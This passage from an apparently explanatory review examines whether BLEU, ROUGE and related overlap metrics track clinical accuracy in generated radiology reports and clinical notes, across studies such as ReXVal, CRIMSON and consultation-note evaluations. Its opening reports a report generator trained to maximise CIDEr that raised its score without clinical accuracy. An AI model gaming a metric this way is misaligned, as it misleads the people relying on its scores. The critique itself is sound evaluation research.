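Giving rare phrases more weight than common ones, as the overlap metric CIDEr does, doesn't stop a program from learning to raise its score without becoming clinically accurate. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) describes a model trained only to maximise CIDEr. It did best on the language metrics, but its clinical accuracy was not significantly better than that of calling every patient healthy.

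Short answers can score too low. In one case from Mall and colleagues, the reference uses 46 words to describe wear in the neck, including narrowed discs and a slightly displaced vertebra. MedGemma-27B answered "Cervical spondylosis", the medical name for age-related wear in the neck. A clinician would accept that answer, but neither word occurs in the reference, so BLEU and ROUGE-L are both zero. Even if both words had matched in order, ROUGE-L would be only 0.083. In another case, the same model's non-answer about a shoulder injury, "Cannot be determined from this image", also scored zero on both metrics.

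Mall and colleagues also compare two full reports on one chest X-ray. The acceptable report has a ROUGE-L of 0.199 and a BLEU of 0.054. The unacceptable one, which denies a pleural effusion that is present, has 0.187 and 0.048. Harrison.ai picked these cases as illustrations, and in a pelvic case ROUGE-L did score a good report (0.345) well above the useless answer "Pelvic asymmetry" (0.038). The examples therefore show that right and wrong reports can get nearly the same score, but not how often this happens.

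Length also helps explain the ROUGE-1 of 0.25 in *Automated generation of discharge summaries*. The physicians' treatment section averaged 2,047 characters and the model's averaged 886, so recall for that section could hardly exceed 43% even if every word matched. In a sample of ten cases, only 54% of the physicians' text appeared in the data the model received, so the model would have had to guess the rest. Five clinicians and medical students who compared five of the summaries with that input gave average ratings between 3.7 and 4.0 out of 5.

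Length also affects expert scores, because a longer report contains more statements that can be wrong. Across all the reports in ReXVal, Schwartz and colleagues found a Kendall's tau-b of 0.546 between report length and the number of errors radiologists counted. They therefore compare reports only with others on the same X-ray.

### Scoring a summary against its source

When nobody has written a reference summary, scoring a summary against its source text favours longer summaries, which defeats the purpose of summarising. Suppose a patient record has 1,000 words and a perfect 100-word summary uses only words from it. Its ROUGE-1 recall is 0.10 and its F1 is 0.18. A padded 300-word summary gets 0.30 and 0.46, and an unedited copy of the record gets 1 on both. BLEU's brevity penalty reduces the 100-word summary's score to almost nothing.

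Only precision has a sensible meaning here, since it measures how much of the summary's wording comes from the record. But a summary that shortens "denies chest pain" to "chest pain" still has a precision of 1, like the candidate that dropped "no" in the pleural effusion example.

### Why fixed thresholds fail

*KeyCap3D*, which called its BLEU-1 of 0.54 "excellent", also treats a BLEU-1 above 0.4 and a BLEU-2 above 0.3 as satisfactory for medical reports. It cites the original 2002 BLEU paper, which is about translation, for both thresholds. The all-normal report by Pino and colleagues, written without looking at an X-ray, would pass both with scores of 0.455 and 0.312.

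A score in this range can hide errors, as the sample output in *KeyCap3D* shows. The reference places dead tissue in the right parietal and frontal lobes. The generated caption places it in the parietal and occipital lobes, yet *KeyCap3D* lists this among the details the model got right. The caption also breaks off mid-sentence. The average score comes from 20 of roughly 74 test patients and has no confidence interval, so it would be a weak basis for a verdict even if the threshold made sense.

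A threshold also doesn't account for where the reference came from. Serapio and colleagues' model had a ROUGE-L of 46.5 on CT reports when radiologists had written the references independently. In a separate test on 60 chest CT reports, five radiologists edited impressions written by the model or by another radiologist, and the edited versions served as the references. The model's ROUGE-L was 84. Serapio and colleagues warn against comparing this score with the 46.5, because in the second test the reference began as a copy of the candidate. It is better compared with the 89 that the other radiologists' impressions scored under the same procedure.

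Reporting what a trivial baseline and a human writer score against the same references seems more useful than setting a threshold. A BLEU-1 of 0.54 would be easier to interpret alongside the score from using the same description of a typical brain tumour as the caption for every case.

### Where the wording is nearly fixed

Overlap is a fairer measure when there is nearly one right way to write the output. The clearest case is dictation, where the correct transcript is what the speaker said. Researchers usually score transcripts by the character error rate, which is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to correct the transcript, divided by the length of the correct version. Even this rate ignores how much an error matters, so a wrong digit in the size of a tumour counts the same as a wrong letter in "the".

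Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation*, tested a task one step away from dictation. Doctors in Taiwan made 125 simulated recordings, in mixed Chinese and English, of the description that a pathologist gives of a tissue specimen before it goes under the microscope. Speech recognition software transcribed them, and three language models turned the transcripts into English reports, with instructions to add nothing. Two pathologists ranked the results. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR put the models in the same order as the error rates did:

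| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Reports with any error | Reports with a factual or other report error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.644 | 0.842 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.314 | 0.675 | 0.604 | 45.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.076 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 92.8% | 86.4% |

The agreement is real, but it rests on only three models, which differ so much that almost any metric would rank them correctly. The last column also gives BLEU less support. Llama's BLEU is less than half of Qwen's, but Llama made factual or similar errors in only 28 reports, compared with Qwen's 20. The two differ more in how often they added irrelevant text, such as comments to the user, which appeared in 30.4% of Llama's reports and 1.6% of Qwen's. In this task, then, overlap was good at detecting output that did not look like a pathology report. Lin, Chang and colleagues do not give correlations for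 single reports, so the study can't show whether low scores identify the reports with wrong measurements.

Templated text is similar, as are some forensic timeline tasks with a fixed output format. If every correct report uses the same sentences and only the facts vary, any mismatch is probably a factual one. But the fixed sentences still supply most of the matches, so a wrong fact lowers the score only slightly. Comparing only the facts, field by field, makes more sense for such text.

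Overlap is also reasonable when the reference is the doctor's own correction of the candidate, as in Serapio and colleagues' editing test, because it then measures how much the doctor had to change, which is close to usefulness. Readers changed an average of 12.3 words in the model's impressions and 5.7 in the radiologists'. Overlap only works here if the doctor catches the mistakes, because an overlooked error stays in the reference and counts as a match. The readers in this test could not see the CT scans.

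### Whether more references would help

IBM's team designed BLEU to use several references per text. Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring programs against several clinically equivalent references and reporting how much the scores and rankings vary. This would show when a ranking depends on style, but it would not make any one score more accurate. Because all the versions come from one radiologist's report, they also share its omissions and mistakes.

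*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) compared BLEU scores with human ratings of translation systems and found that using several references instead of one did not make BLEU agree better with the ratings. When people paraphrased the standard references as heavily as they could, BLEU scores were much lower but correlated better with the human ratings, especially for the strongest systems. A plausible reason is that a heavy paraphrase removes the stock phrases that every system gets right. Radiology reports have many such phrases, so the method may be worth trying there, but a paraphrase would still omit whatever the original radiologist omitted.

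Only independent references, written by radiologists who each read the scan, could fill those gaps. Adding two for each of the 3,269 studies in the official MIMIC-CXR test set would take more than 6,500 readings, but these would be needed only once, since every later program could use them. However, BLEU counts a match with any reference, so when two radiologists disagree about a finding, a candidate report can match either of them.

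## Agreement with radiologists

Tests with planted errors show how a metric reacts to deliberate changes to a report. To find out whether its scores also track mistakes nobody planted, researchers compare them with radiologists' error counts or quality ratings. Radiology has more of these comparisons than any other kind of clinical text, and the results for BLEU and ROUGE conflict. Some show no agreement with radiologists, and others show nearly as much as for metrics designed for radiology.

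### How to read the coefficients

Most of these studies use Kendall's coefficient. If no two reports tie, a coefficient of 0.5 means the metric ranks 75% of report pairs in the same order as the radiologists, 0.15 means 57.5%, and 0 means 50%, the rate expected by chance. Spearman's coefficient tends to be higher for the same data. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, note that a Spearman coefficient of about 0.7 can correspond to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.5.

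A good metric correlates negatively with the number of errors radiologists count and positively with their ratings of quality. Many papers on error counts drop the minus sign to make comparison easier, as Bologna and colleagues do. This is harmless only if the correlation is negative, and for some metrics it isn't. In the data of Xu and colleagues, a score based on CheXbert, a program that checks reports for 14 common chest X-ray labels, had a correlation of +0.074 with the number of significant errors, so reports with more errors scored slightly higher. Without its sign, that figure would look like weak agreement with the radiologists.

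### ReXVal

Most developers of radiology metrics have tested them on ReXVal, which Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. They drew 50 studies at random from the test set of MIMIC-CXR and used the impression section of each radiologist's report as the reference. For each reference, they picked four candidates from the archive's other reports, about 185,000 in all. These were the reports that scored highest against the reference on BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph, respectively. RadGraph is a program that extracts the findings and body parts in a report and the links between them.

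Radiologists, not a program, wrote the candidate reports in ReXVal. Each one describes a different X-ray from its reference report, so its errors are the differences between two patients.

Six radiologists, all members of the research team, saw each reference with its four candidates in random order, without knowing where the candidates came from. They counted errors of six types: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make, and a missing comparison. They also marked each error as clinically significant or not. The radiologists often counted different numbers of errors in the same report, so the team averaged their counts.

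In the team's first analysis, from 2022, BLEU did about as well as the other metrics. Its absolute Kendall correlation with the number of significant errors was 0.445, compared with 0.496 for BERTScore, 0.459 for RadGraph and 0.418 for CheXbert. Later accounts are harsher. The review *Faithful AI in Medicine* lists BLEU among the metrics that were not aligned with the radiologists and RadGraph among the more reliable ones, although their 2022 coefficients differ by only 0.014. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, a news item on the 2023 journal version, calls the metrics as a group "good but not great" and says they failed to identify clinical errors reliably.

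Even the order of the four metrics is doubtful. The team reported a 95% interval of 0.442 to 0.448 for BLEU's coefficient, which is far too narrow for 50 studies. They resampled the studies 1,000 times and appear to have calculated the interval for the average of the 1,000 results, which would make it about 32 times too narrow (the square root of 1,000). Widened by that factor, it runs from about 0.35 to 0.54 and includes the coefficients of all four metrics.

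The archive reports that scored highest on BLEU against their references averaged 0.61 significant false findings each, compared with 0.36 for the highest scorers on BERTScore and 0.30 for those on RadGraph. The closest BLEU match in the whole archive therefore often reported something that the reference did not.

BLEU did better when the team compared whole systems. They scored five report generators and a baseline that returned a random report for each X-ray. BLEU and RadGraph placed all five generators above the baseline, but BERTScore and CheXbert did not. Beating random reports is a low bar, but this result is why the team combined BLEU with RadGraph in their composite metric, RadCliQ.

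### ReXVal again, in 2026

In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) tested their own metric on ReXVal. The metric uses a language model to find the errors in a report and weight them by clinical severity. They calculated Kendall's coefficient separately for each of the four sets of candidates, so each figure is based on 50 reports. The table shows the correlation with the number of significant errors, again without the minus sign.

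| Candidates with the highest score on | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| BERTScore | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| RadGraph | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BLEU | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

ROUGE-L does surprisingly well, beating BLEU and BERTScore in every row. It ties with CRIMSON on the candidates that BLEU selected. It also beats RadGraph in two of the four sets and ties with it in another.

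BLEU varies much more. It does best on its own selection and is close to useless on RadGraph's. A plausible reason is that RadGraph selects reports that mention the same findings in whatever wording, so the number of exact word runs they share with the reference is largely a matter of luck. (Baharoon and colleagues also used different software from the original team, whose BLEU stopped at word pairs, so the two sets of BLEU figures are not strictly comparable.)

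Each row has 50 reports, so most of these differences are uncertain. On the candidates that BLEU selected, the 95% intervals overlap, at 0.34 to 0.68 for BLEU and 0.52 to 0.79 for ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L is clearly ahead of BLEU only on the candidates that RadGraph selected, where ROUGE-L's interval starts at 0.38 and BLEU's ends at 0.34.

A coefficient of 0.54 is also less impressive than it looks, since report length alone reached 0.546 in the analysis by Schwartz and colleagues. The comparison is rough because their figure covers all the candidates together, but in two of the four rows ROUGE-L agrees with the radiologists no better than a word count would.

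### Hard cases and paired comparisons

Baharoon and colleagues also built RadJudge, a set of 30 difficult cases, three in each of ten categories. Each case has several candidate reports, and three chest radiologists had to agree on their ranking. A metric passes a case if it ranks the candidates the same way. When the radiologists saw no clinical difference between candidates, the metric must score them within 0.01 of each other.

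ROUGE-L passed 2 of the 30 cases, BLEU 4, BERTScore 6, GREEN 10 and CRIMSON all 30. ROUGE-L and BLEU each passed one case about a false finding and one about a wrong measurement. BLEU also passed one paraphrase case and one about clinical practicality. Neither metric passed any of the cases on the location of a finding, on partly correct findings, or on weighing a serious error against a trivial one.

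The results are weak evidence of how often the metrics fail in ordinary use. Baharoon and colleagues wrote the cases around the principles on which they had designed CRIMSON, so its perfect score is unsurprising. Three of the cases depend on the patient's age or the reason for the scan. Leaving out calcium deposits in the aorta, for example, matters more in a young patient than in an old one. CRIMSON receives this information, but a formula that compares two reports cannot use it. The 0.01 rule is also very difficult for overlap metrics to meet, because two correct reports with different wording almost never get the same score, a defect the paraphrase tests had already exposed.

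RadPref, from the same paper, is closer to ordinary use. Each of its 100 cases has a reference and two candidates. A candidate could be a report written by the model MedGemma, a report picked at random, a report similar to the reference, or a text in which a language model had edited, added or removed findings. Three chest radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference). For each case, Baharoon and colleagues compared the difference between the two candidates' ratings with the difference between their metric scores. Of all the metrics they tested, CRIMSON agreed most closely with the radiologists, almost as closely as the radiologists agreed with one another.

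Both candidates in a RadPref case concern the same patient, so a metric gains no advantage from some X-rays being easier to describe than others. Some pairs must be easy to rank, though. When one candidate is a random report and the other is a lightly edited copy of the reference, almost any metric will score the edited copy higher.

### Reports that programs wrote

Researchers mostly use BLEU and ROUGE to score report generators, and the data of Xu and colleagues match that use most closely. Their 624 candidates came from CheXagent, MAIRA-2, and a model trained by the team that created the CheXpert-Plus archive. The references came from three public archives. Of the 208 studies, 148 cover the findings section and 60 the impression. Radiologists counted errors in the six ReXVal categories and added a seventh for bad grammar or unreadable text.

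The table gives Kendall's coefficients, with 95% intervals, for all pairs of reports and for only the pairs about the same study. Xu and colleagues kept the minus sign, so a negative coefficient is good.

| Metric | All pairs | Interval | Same study only | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.183 | −0.246 to −0.122 | −0.195 | −0.295 to −0.087 |
| BERTScore | −0.027 | −0.085 to 0.032 | −0.160 | −0.260 to −0.059 |
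| BLEU | 0.034 | −0.020 to 0.086 | −0.153 | −0.273 to −0.029 |

ROUGE had a coefficient of −0.038 over all pairs, with an interval that includes zero, and it was not among the best three metrics within studies. GREEN was the best of nine metrics over all pairs, but its coefficient of −0.183 means that it orders only about 59% of pairs correctly. Within studies, the intervals for GREEN and BLEU overlap almost completely.

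BLEU's within-study result is weaker than it looks because it rests on only 89 of the 208 studies, while BERTScore's rests on 188. A study is excluded when all three candidates tie on either error count or metric score. BERTScore hardly ever gives two reports the same score, so in the 20 studies missing from its total, all three candidates probably had the same number of errors. That leaves about 99 studies in which the errors differed but BLEU gave all three candidates the same score. That score was most likely zero, since these generators averaged only about 2 to 6 BLEU points out of 100 on the archives that Xu and colleagues tested. BLEU does track significant errors when it gives the candidates different scores, but in nearly half of all the studies it did not.

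The results also depend on the section of the report. On impressions, which are short, ROUGE reached −0.215 within studies, about the same as BERTScore's −0.225. On findings, BLEU reached −0.168 and GREEN −0.196.

Xu and colleagues also split the significant errors by type, and nearly every metric did badly. Metrics based on lists of diagnoses tracked missing findings well, with coefficients of about −0.5, and GREEN reached −0.25. For false findings, wrong locations and wrong severity, even the three best metrics had intervals that include zero. For wrong severity, the coefficient was −0.001 for BLEU and 0.007 for ROUGE. ROUGE's coefficient for wrong location was −0.018. These results are expected for BLEU and ROUGE, given their formulas. They are more concerning for GREEN, which was designed to find such errors but reached only −0.082 on false findings.

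Bologna and colleagues retested several language-model-based metrics on the same reports and on RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging. CRIMSON's coefficients fell from 0.61–0.71 on ReXVal to 0.20–0.26 on the reports from Xu and colleagues, depending on the language model behind it. GREEN's fell from 0.62–0.70 to 0.29–0.33. So ReXVal seems to be an easy test for every metric, and ROUGE-L's high coefficients there are partly due to the data.

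Bologna and colleagues left the overlap metrics out of the retest, reasoning that earlier work had shown them to agree less well with experts. That is true in the comparison over all pairs, but the earlier data are much less decisive within studies, so a direct comparison on RaTE-Eval would have been useful.

### CT reports on which the metrics disagree

Reports on CT scans are longer than chest X-ray reports and use a larger vocabulary. Sharma and colleagues attached seven language models to the same image encoder, trained them on a public collection of chest CT scans, and evaluated the resulting reports in three tests using eight metrics.

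In the rephrasing test, a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, reworded the generated reports with instructions to keep the clinical meaning. A good metric's scores should barely change. The scores of BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore fell by between 1% and 49%, depending on the metric and the program that wrote the report. RadGraph was even less stable, with changes between −42% and +69%. The most stable metrics were GREEN and CRG, which compares the abnormality labels in the two reports. Nobody independently checked that the rewording kept the meaning, so some of the drops may reflect real clinical differences.

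Most of the planted errors in the error test named the wrong side or reversed a negation. GREEN fell by 0.08 after one error, 0.13 after two and 0.61 after several. RadGraph fell by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.40 in the same cases. None of the eight metrics changed much after a single error, although naming the wrong side once can be as dangerous as any number of errors.

The last test compared the metrics with expert ratings. For each of the seven programs, Sharma and colleagues picked the 25 reports on which the eight metrics disagreed most, 175 in all, and clinical experts rated them. A higher rating meant a better report, so a good metric correlates positively with the ratings. Spearman's coefficient was 0.70 for GREEN, 0.53 for RadGraph, and between 0.26 and 0.35 (roughly 0.2 on Kendall's scale) for the four metrics that compare wording. CRG was stable under rephrasing but had a negative correlation,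 so ignoring wording does not by itself make a metric a good guide to quality.

These figures come from reports selected because the metrics disagreed strongly on them. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore mostly agree with one another, so these are often reports on which those four differ from the other metrics. The experts mostly sided with GREEN. They could have sided with the overlap metrics, so the selection doesn't make the test unfair. But it excludes reports that all the metrics scored similarly, and the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample. Only two experts took part, and the second gave an opinion only on unclear cases, so the ratings largely reflect one person's judgement.

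### A dental study in favour of overlap

The best evidence for BLEU and ROUGE comes from dentistry. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a program that writes reports on cone-beam CT scans, which are three-dimensional images of the teeth and jaws. They collected seven reports for each scan: the program's draft, one each from a novice, an intermediate and a senior radiologist working alone, and three from radiologists who edited the draft.

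Expert radiologists ranked the reports, scored their quality, and counted omissions and incorrect statements. One clinician from each of four dental departments also ranked and scored reports, on 25 randomly chosen cases per department. Rank 1 is best and lower quality scores are better, so a negative correlation again indicates agreement. Each range in the table covers the Spearman coefficients of both BLEU and ROUGE-L.

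| What the experts recorded | Radiologists | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | −0.45 to −0.48 | |
| Incorrect statements | −0.32 to −0.36 | |
| Preference rank | −0.34 to −0.39 | −0.53 to −0.56 |
| Factual consistency | | −0.43 to −0.45 |
| Medical safety | | −0.45 to −0.48 |
| Clinical usefulness | | −0.48 to −0.49 |

These correlations are moderate. Wu and colleagues conclude that BLEU and ROUGE-L are "useful high-throughput proxies" for preference and completeness, but that only experts can judge safety and correctness.

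It makes sense that omissions correlate more strongly with ROUGE-L than incorrect statements do. In one of the published cases, the reference lists a cyst in the upper jaw, four impacted wisdom teeth, earlier dental work and inflamed sinuses. The novice described only the cyst and the sinuses. Omitting a finding removes all its words from the candidate, which lowers ROUGE-L, while a wrong tooth number changes only one word.

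Some of the correlation probably comes from the writers' different levels of experience. BLEU-4 was 0.07 for novices, 0.23 for intermediate radiologists and 0.36 for senior ones. Senior radiologists make fewer mistakes, and they probably also write more like the experts behind the reference reports. If so, BLEU and the expert scores both rise with experience, and they would correlate even if BLEU did not score a radiologist's good reports higher than the same radiologist's bad ones.

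The program's drafts were an exception to this pattern. They had a BLEU-4 of 0.30 and a ROUGE-L of 0.47, higher than the intermediate radiologists' 0.23 and 0.41, but the expert radiologists rated them less clinically useful (2.91 against 2.42 on a four-point scale where lower is better). Wu and colleagues suggest that template phrases raised the program's scores without making its statements about individual lesions correct. They also found that editing the draft raised BLEU for radiologists at every level of experience (by 129% for novices), while the number of incorrect statements increased in some specialties. In their discussion they describe the agreement between clinicians and the language metrics as relatively weak, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "useful proxies" a few pages earlier.

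The study supports using overlap metrics to spot incomplete reports written in one hospital's house style. It gives much less support for using them to compare the outputs of different programs, as most papers do.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether a study compares reports across patients or only within one patient. The invented scores below show how much this can matter, using two imaginary metrics and three candidate reports for each of two patients.

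| | Patient A: score (errors) | Patient B: score (errors) | Kendall within each patient | Kendall over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric that is always right about one patient | 0.30 (4), 0.25 (5), 0.20 (6) | 0.10 (1), 0.05 (2), 0.00 (3) | −1 | +0.2 |
| Metric that is always wrong about one patient | 0.30 (3), 0.25 (2), 0.20 (1) | 0.10 (6), 0.05 (5), 0.00 (4) | +1 | −0.2 |

The metric in the top row ranks each patient's candidates perfectly. But it gives higher scores to all of patient A's reports, which contain more errors than patient B's, and 9 of the 15 pairs compare A with B. Over all pairs, it therefore looks slightly worse than chance. The metric in the bottom row ranks each patient's candidates in reverse order, yet looks slightly better than chance over all pairs because patient A's reports have both higher scores and fewer errors.

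In Xu and colleagues' data, BLEU resembles the top row. Longer findings sections can contain more errors, but they are also more likely to share a run of four words with the reference, which lifts BLEU above zero. This would cancel the weak relation between BLEU and errors within studies.

ROUGE-L on ReXVal probably gets some of its agreement the way the bottom row does. Many chest X-rays are normal, and an archive of 185,000 reports will often contain an exact copy of a short normal impression, which scores 1 and has no errors. An unusual combination of findings has no close match in the archive, so its candidates score low and contain several errors. A metric can get a good coefficient just by separating easy patients from hard ones. When Schwartz and colleagues compared only ReXVal candidates for the same X-ray, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 picked the more complete one about half the time. (This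 covers only omissions, so ROUGE-L may still do better on other types of error.)

The two analyses suit different uses. A researcher comparing two programs runs both on the same X-rays, so the comparison within studies is the relevant one. Someone who wants a score to flag the worst reports in a hospital's daily output needs a metric that works across patients.

Agreement also depends on how researchers choose the candidate reports. Radiologists wrote the ReXVal candidates, and Yu and colleagues warn that these are of relatively high quality and may not represent generated reports that differ a lot from the reference. The data of Xu and colleagues uses program-written reports, which often differ only slightly from one another. The release has a little over 450 labels for significant errors across 624 reports, so many reports have none, and a metric has to separate those from reports with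 one. RadJudge and the CT test use deliberately difficult cases.

A metric's agreement with experts also depends on what the experts record. Bologna and colleagues tested a version of GREEN that adds up the errors the language model finds. Its agreement with radiologists was 0.51 to 0.56 on the reports from Xu and colleagues, where the radiologists had also counted errors. On RaTE-Eval, where experts gave an overall score from 0 to 5, agreement was only 0.19 to 0.25, and the ordinary GREEN score did better than the count. RaTE-Eval also covers more body parts and types of scan, so the different kind of expert judgement may not explain the whole drop.

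Finally, some of the studies are small. For *Automatic Radiology Report Generation*, a 2025 conference paper, Santomauro, Gallesio and colleagues had two radiologists count the errors in 50 generated reports. The radiologists could not evaluate three of them, and each found no errors in 29 of the remaining 47. BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all tended to fall as errors increased, but their Kendall coefficients were weak. With 29 reports tied at zero errors, more than a third of all pairs provide no evidence of whether a metric ranks reports correctly. Reports with few or no errors also received very different scores, which Santomauro and colleagues attribute to the many ways of reporting the same findings correctly.

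## Agreement with clinicians on notes and summaries

A radiologist describes one set of images, but a doctor writing a consultation note or a summary of a hospital stay has to choose a few facts from a long conversation or a thick record. Two good doctors will choose different facts, and an overlap metric compares the generated text with one doctor's choices.

Reiter and Belz ran an early test of automatic metrics on weather forecasts in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009). They compared six ways of generating wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs with forecasts written by humans. Fourteen people used to reading such forecasts rated the texts for clarity and accuracy. Across the seven sources, BLEU's Pearson correlation was 0.58 with average clarity and −0.28 with average accuracy. A simple template program came second for accuracy but last on all five metrics. When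 Reiter and Belz kept only texts that conveyed the same content, BLEU's correlation with clarity rose to 0.86. Seven data points are very few, and none of the correlations with accuracy was significant. But the pattern makes sense, because BLEU comes from machine translation, where the source text already determines the content.

Reiter also worked on BabyTalk, a project to summarise monitoring data from a neonatal intensive care unit. Its BT-45 program was tested more directly. Doctors and nurses away from the ward read its summaries and chose treatments, which the researchers checked against a gold standard. Tests of this kind cost about £20,000 and took six months. Their results can also differ from readers' stated preferences. In an earlier experiment in the same field, clinicians preferred graphs but made better decisions from human-written text. Reiter and Belz knew of no work on translation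 or summarisation in which a metric correlated strongly with how well readers performed a task. The newer clinical studies compare metrics with ratings, error counts and editing times, which are easier to collect than decisions.

### Consultation notes

In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) had five general practitioners (GPs) listen to 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each. For each consultation, every GP took notes and then corrected five candidate notes. Summarisation models had written four of these, and the doctor who held the consultation had written the fifth, but the GPs were not told that a doctor had written one. Software timed the corrections, and the GPs listed every incorrect statement and omission. The work took each GP about 30 hours.

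The team then computed 18 automatic metrics against three references: the consulting doctor's note, the GP's own listening notes, and the GP's corrected version of the candidate. The table gives Spearman's correlation with editing time, with signs changed so that a higher number always means better agreement. Edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) is the number of character changes, and dividing it by length gives the character error rate.

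| Metric | Consulting doctor's note | GP's listening notes | GP's corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.547 | 0.453 | 0.780 |
| BERTScore | 0.497 | 0.340 | 0.688 |
| METEOR | 0.415 | 0.203 | 0.667 |
| BLEU | 0.382 | 0.098 | 0.642 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.334 | 0.160 | 0.627 |

Moramarco and colleagues report a baseline, the number of sentences in the candidate, which correlates with editing time at 0.413. Against the consulting doctor's note, BLEU and ROUGE-1 do worse than this baseline and METEOR matches it. Against the listening notes, only edit distance beats it. The first column probably overstates every metric's correlation, because one candidate in five was the consulting doctor's note itself, which would match that reference perfectly and was usually among the best. The correlations in the last column are high because the reference began as a copy of the candidate,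 as in Serapio and colleagues' editing test.

Surprisingly, counting character edits does as well as using a language model. Moramarco and colleagues suggest that editing time measures the work of turning a bad note into a good one, and edit distance measures nearly the same thing. But an error that takes little work to fix can still be dangerous. One generated note said that a patient's brother had diabetes when the mother had it, and changing "brother" to "mother" takes two character edits. The GPs marked which errors were critical, but the correlations count all errors alike.

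Averaged over the three references, BLEU's correlation was 0.685 with the number of omissions and 0.447 with the number of incorrect statements. Sentence count alone reached 0.183 and 0.52, so BLEU does much better than sentence count for omissions but no better for incorrect statements. As expected, ROUGE-L recall correlates better with omissions than precision does (0.660 against 0.306), and precision correlates better with incorrect statements (0.607 against 0.374).

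### Omissions and invented facts

*An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023) tested 21 metrics on seven datasets of machine-written notes and summaries. For three datasets, annotators with medical backgrounds listed the facts in each generated text and its reference, and the team computed the share of reference facts that were omitted and the share of generated facts that were invented. For the other four, which each cover one section of a consultation note, annotators highlighted wrong phrases and marked missing ones, and the team divided the counts by the length of the text.

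The table shows Pearson's correlation between these error measures and ROUGE-1 recall, for which a negative value is good.

| Dataset | Pairs of texts | Words per reference | Invented facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short notes on dialogues (MTS-Dialog) | 400 | 36 | 0.02 | −0.60 |
| Radiology impressions (MEDIQA-RRS) | 182 | 28 | −0.22 | −0.74 |
| Whole consultation notes (CONSULT-FACTS) | 54 | 214 | −0.39 | −0.84 |
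| Patient history sections | 3,397 | 336 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Assessment sections | 3,141 | 177 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Examination sections | 2,144 | 137 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Results sections | 540 | 15 | −0.09 | −0.19 |

ROUGE did best on the 54 whole notes, where the F1 versions of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L beat every other metric on the team's combined score for facts, inventions and omissions. Ben Abacha and colleagues caution that the references in that collection began as drafts by summarisation models, which makes them likely to share words with other machine-written notes.

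The drafts can't be the whole explanation, because the four sets of sections come from the same collection and ROUGE is weak on all of them. Chance can't explain the gap either, because a correlation of −0.84 across 54 notes has a 95% interval of roughly −0.74 to −0.90. The counting method may be part of the explanation. The three datasets with strong correlations for omissions are the ones with lists of facts, and a count of highlighted phrases may be a noisier measure.

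No metric tested was clearly better overall than ROUGE-1 recall, which scored 0.48 on the combined measure, averaged over the datasets. The best metrics, BERTScore recall and an ensemble that includes ROUGE-1, scored 0.49. The gap is wider for invented facts, where ROUGE-1 recall averaged −0.20 and a metric that uses a language model and gives medical words extra weight averaged −0.38.

### The case for ROUGE-1 on long notes

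Ambient documentation software drafts clinical notes from the audio of consultations. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* (Chim, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models would include private facts about other people in these notes, such as a colleague's political views. The researchers measured the quality of the notes with ROUGE-1 recall. They give three reasons for this choice. Drugs, findings and diagnoses usually appear in exact terms, so shared words are a practical proxy for recovered content. Ben Abacha and colleagues had found a reasonable correlation with human judgement on long notes. ROUGE can also score a whole note, whereas metrics built on a model like BERT must truncate or split it.

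BERT can process at most 512 tokens, and Ben Abacha and colleagues found that 31% of the notes in their collection were longer. But BERTScore's correlations barely changed when they used a version that covers long texts in overlapping windows, so the cut-off may have little effect.

The appeal to earlier correlations is weaker, since the good results for whole notes come from those 54 texts. On the history sections, the longest texts in the seven datasets, ROUGE-1 recall correlated at −0.20 with invented content and −0.18 with omissions. Chim and colleagues' references also began as automatic drafts, which experts then edited, so their ROUGE scores may favour whichever model's wording is closest to the drafting program's.

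Some clinical terms are exact. Lisinopril, for example, has only one generic name. But in Moramarco and colleagues' data, one consulting doctor wrote "T2 DM" for type 2 diabetes, and another wrote "3/7 hx of diarrhea" for a three-day history of it. A candidate that spells out these abbreviations loses most of the matches with a reference that uses them. ROUGE-1 also gives the same credit for "lisinopril" whether the candidate describes the patient as starting the drug, stopping it or being allergic to it.

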